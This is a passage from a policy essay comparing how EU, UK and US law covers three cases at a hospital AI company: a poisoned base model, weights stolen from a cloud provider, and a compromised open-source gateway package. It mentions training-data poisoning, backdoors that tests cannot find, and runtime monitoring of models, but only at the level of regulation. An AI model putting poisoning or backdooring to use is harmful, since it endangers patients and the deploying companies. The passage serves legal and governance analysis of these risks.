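This considerably weakens the argument for a gap, because the neocloud has a legal duty to protect its machines. But the customer may not hear about a breach that the neocloud reports to the authorities. NIS2 requires providers, where appropriate, to tell customers about significant incidents "likely to adversely affect the provision of those services", and copying the hospital company's weights doesn't interrupt its service. The neocloud might therefore have to inform the government within a day but have no clear duty under this rule to inform the company whose model was copied. White & Case describes the Commission's proposed changes to NIS2 as still under negotiation.

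Data-protection law can close that gap if the model's weights count as personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that handles personal data for a customer must report a breach to the customer without undue delay. European data-protection authorities concluded in 2024 that whether weights are personal data depends on the model, in particular on how likely someone is to be able to extract information about individuals from it. The hospital company has a good case that its weights qualify because it trained on patients' letters, while a company that fine-tuned a model on engineering manuals would not.

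Banks have the most complete protection. Since January 2025, an EU regulation called DORA has required their contracts with technology suppliers to include terms such as incident assistance and, for important functions, rights to inspect the supplier. It also lets European financial regulators supervise suppliers that many banks depend on. In November 2025 they named the first 19, including the European businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. DORA directly addresses compounded dependence and the kind of missing contract terms that the US Treasury found at American banks. Its protections do not cover hospitals, which may use the same data centres as banks.

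The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give a first warning within 24 hours when attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product or a severe incident affects its security, and they must also inform affected users. Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. A malicious release like the ones under LiteLLM's name in March 2026 would now probably count as a severe incident if a business sells the product. These duties do not apply to volunteers who give software away without any commercial activity, and they are lighter for foundations that support free software.

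The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend existing rules to larger data centres, companies that manage other organisations' computers, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. It includes a duty to inform affected customers, which would help the hospital company more than the European version does.

US law is more scattered. Publicly listed companies must disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. A cloud provider that stores patient records has up to 60 days to tell the hospital about a breach. CIRCIA, the 2022 law on critical infrastructure, sets a 72-hour reporting limit, but that limit depends on a final rule that the government has repeatedly delayed. Copying a model's weights does not trigger any of these duties unless it affects investors, patients or essential services.

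All of these laws work best when somebody breaks in. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services, for instance by damaging their integrity. An intruder who changes 300 letters in the bucket has plainly caused an incident. The case is much harder if the supplier's writer put 300 wrong doses in the text before sending it. The hospital company still has to manage risks from its suppliers, but a regulator who reads "integrity" as protection against unauthorised changes might decide that no incident took place.

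### Three cases

The table applies the European rules to three cases at the hospital company, assuming that it and its neocloud are large enough for NIS2.

| Case | Rule | Who has the duty | What triggers it | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned base model | AI Act, Article 15 | The hospital company, as provider | A high-risk use, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Other uses; backdoors that tests cannot find |
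| | AI Act, Article 55 | The base model's developer | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation | Most smaller models |
| | NIS2 | The hospital company | Being a regulated healthcare provider | What the model learned before the download |
| Weights copied from the neocloud | AI Act, Article 55 | The base model's developer | As above | The fine-tuned copy, which belongs to someone else |
| | NIS2 | The neocloud | A significant incident | A clear duty to tell the customer if the service keeps running |
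| | GDPR | The neocloud, then the hospital company | A breach of personal data | Weights that reveal nothing about individuals |
| Compromised gateway package | AI Act, Article 25(4) | Nobody, if the package is free and open-source | – | The package itself |
| | Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer | An exploited flaw or severe incident, since September 2026 | Packages from unpaid volunteers |
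| | NIS2 | The hospital company | A significant incident on its own systems | Other companies that installed the package |

Theft of copied weights is covered best. At least one company close to the theft has a duty under two laws, and a contract clause promising prompt notice would cover most of the remaining gaps. For a company outside healthcare whose weights contain no personal data, that clause may be the only guarantee of a warning.

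The maintainer of the gateway package has to warn users if it is a business that sells a paid version, but not if it is a volunteer, even when the package is just as popular. A heavy legal duty on someone who works for free would be hard to justify. It would be more practical to put duties on the companies that depend on the package or on the registry that distributes it, though a registry can't inspect every release for malicious code before people install it.

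The poisoned base model is the worst case, even though it has the most specific rule. The attack is named in Article 15, but once that article starts to apply, the duty will fall on the hospital company, which did not train the model and cannot see the training data. The developer could check the data but has no comparable duty unless its model is very large. None of these rules requires the hub that distributes the model to guarantee what the model learned. If the hospital company uses the model only to draft letters, Article 15 may never apply.

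American law covers less in all three cases. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not cover a base model of Olmo 3's size, the fine-tuned copy or the gateway. Patient-privacy law would cover the copied weights if they revealed patients' health information, and the hospital company would have to rely on contracts for most of the rest.

### Whether AI needs its own rules

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects the premise behind AI governance, that AI is a distinct technology. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024), he argues that "AI" is a label for many applications of computing, all of which depend on computing devices, networks, data and software. He argues that the problems people blame on AI arose earlier with the internet and other forms of computing, so "AI governance" is really digital governance.

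Mueller's 2025 version, *It's Just Distributed Computing*, takes the argument further. It uses three short case studies to show that large machine-learning applications have existed since the rise of the internet and raised similar concerns. Mueller then matches five proposals for governing AI to the four elements. He concludes that controlling AI's capabilities would require control over all four, which amounts to total control of distributed computing. He prefers rules for specific applications and warns that restrictions on the whole system would damage free expression, competition and innovation.

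Most of the incidents described earlier fit both his diagnosis and Sherman's warning against AI exceptionalism. NIS2 also covers the neocloud because it applies regardless of what the machines are used for. An AI law meant to secure every storage bucket and login would mostly duplicate NIS2.

Mueller's remedy of application-specific rules fits these risks less well. A login service shared by 10,000 companies does not belong to any one application, so separate rules for medical AI, hiring and banking could all overlook it, just as risk classes based on use do. Mueller could reasonably reply that general computer security rules should cover shared services, but then application-specific rules aren't enough on their own. He also moves too quickly from governing AI to total control. SB 53's sentence about unreleased weights affects a handful of companies and does not regulate anyone else's computers.

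In *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, Huwyler (2025) argues that AI should be treated separately because existing cybersecurity frameworks are "ill-equipped" for threats in which technical, legal and human failures affect each other. Security teams talk about attacks on algorithms while lawyers and compliance staff talk about liability, so a company may never work out what a poisoned model would cost it. Huwyler proposes a common list of nine kinds of threat, including poisoning, supply-chain attacks and theft of intellectual property, and connects each to types of loss.

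The evidence for the list is modest. Huwyler sorted 133 incidents from a public database, reported between May and November 2025. Every one fitted a category, which is not very surprising when the categories are as broad as "misuse", which accounted for 61 percent. Only seven incidents, or 5 percent, were supply-chain attacks. Mueller could cite this only as weak evidence that infrastructure attacks peculiar to AI are rare, because the database depends on public reports and would not include a copied model or an undiscovered backdoor. Huwyler makes the same point about bias and drift, which companies often do not disclose.

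Another possibility is to put AI-specific duties on the infrastructure itself. Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models while they run, and finds that the technology needed for 15 of them is already in commercial use. The rating covers only whether the technology exists, not whether it withstands an attacker, and none of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Ansari notes that checking individual requests intrudes much more on users' privacy than checking who rents thousands of chips for training. A hospital would have good reason to object if its cloud provider read its clinicians' questions to keep its model safe.

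The two sides disagree more about labels than about particular duties. With a short amendment to NIS2, legislators could require cloud providers to tell customers about any copied data, without having to define AI. That would cover model weights along with everything else in the storage bucket. Existing rules are harder to extend to a poisoned base model, because ordinary security law has no concept of a file that is exactly what its publisher released but does something the publisher never intended. A separate rule makes more sense there, and it would be fairer to start with the developer, who can keep records of the training data, than with the hospital that downloads the model.
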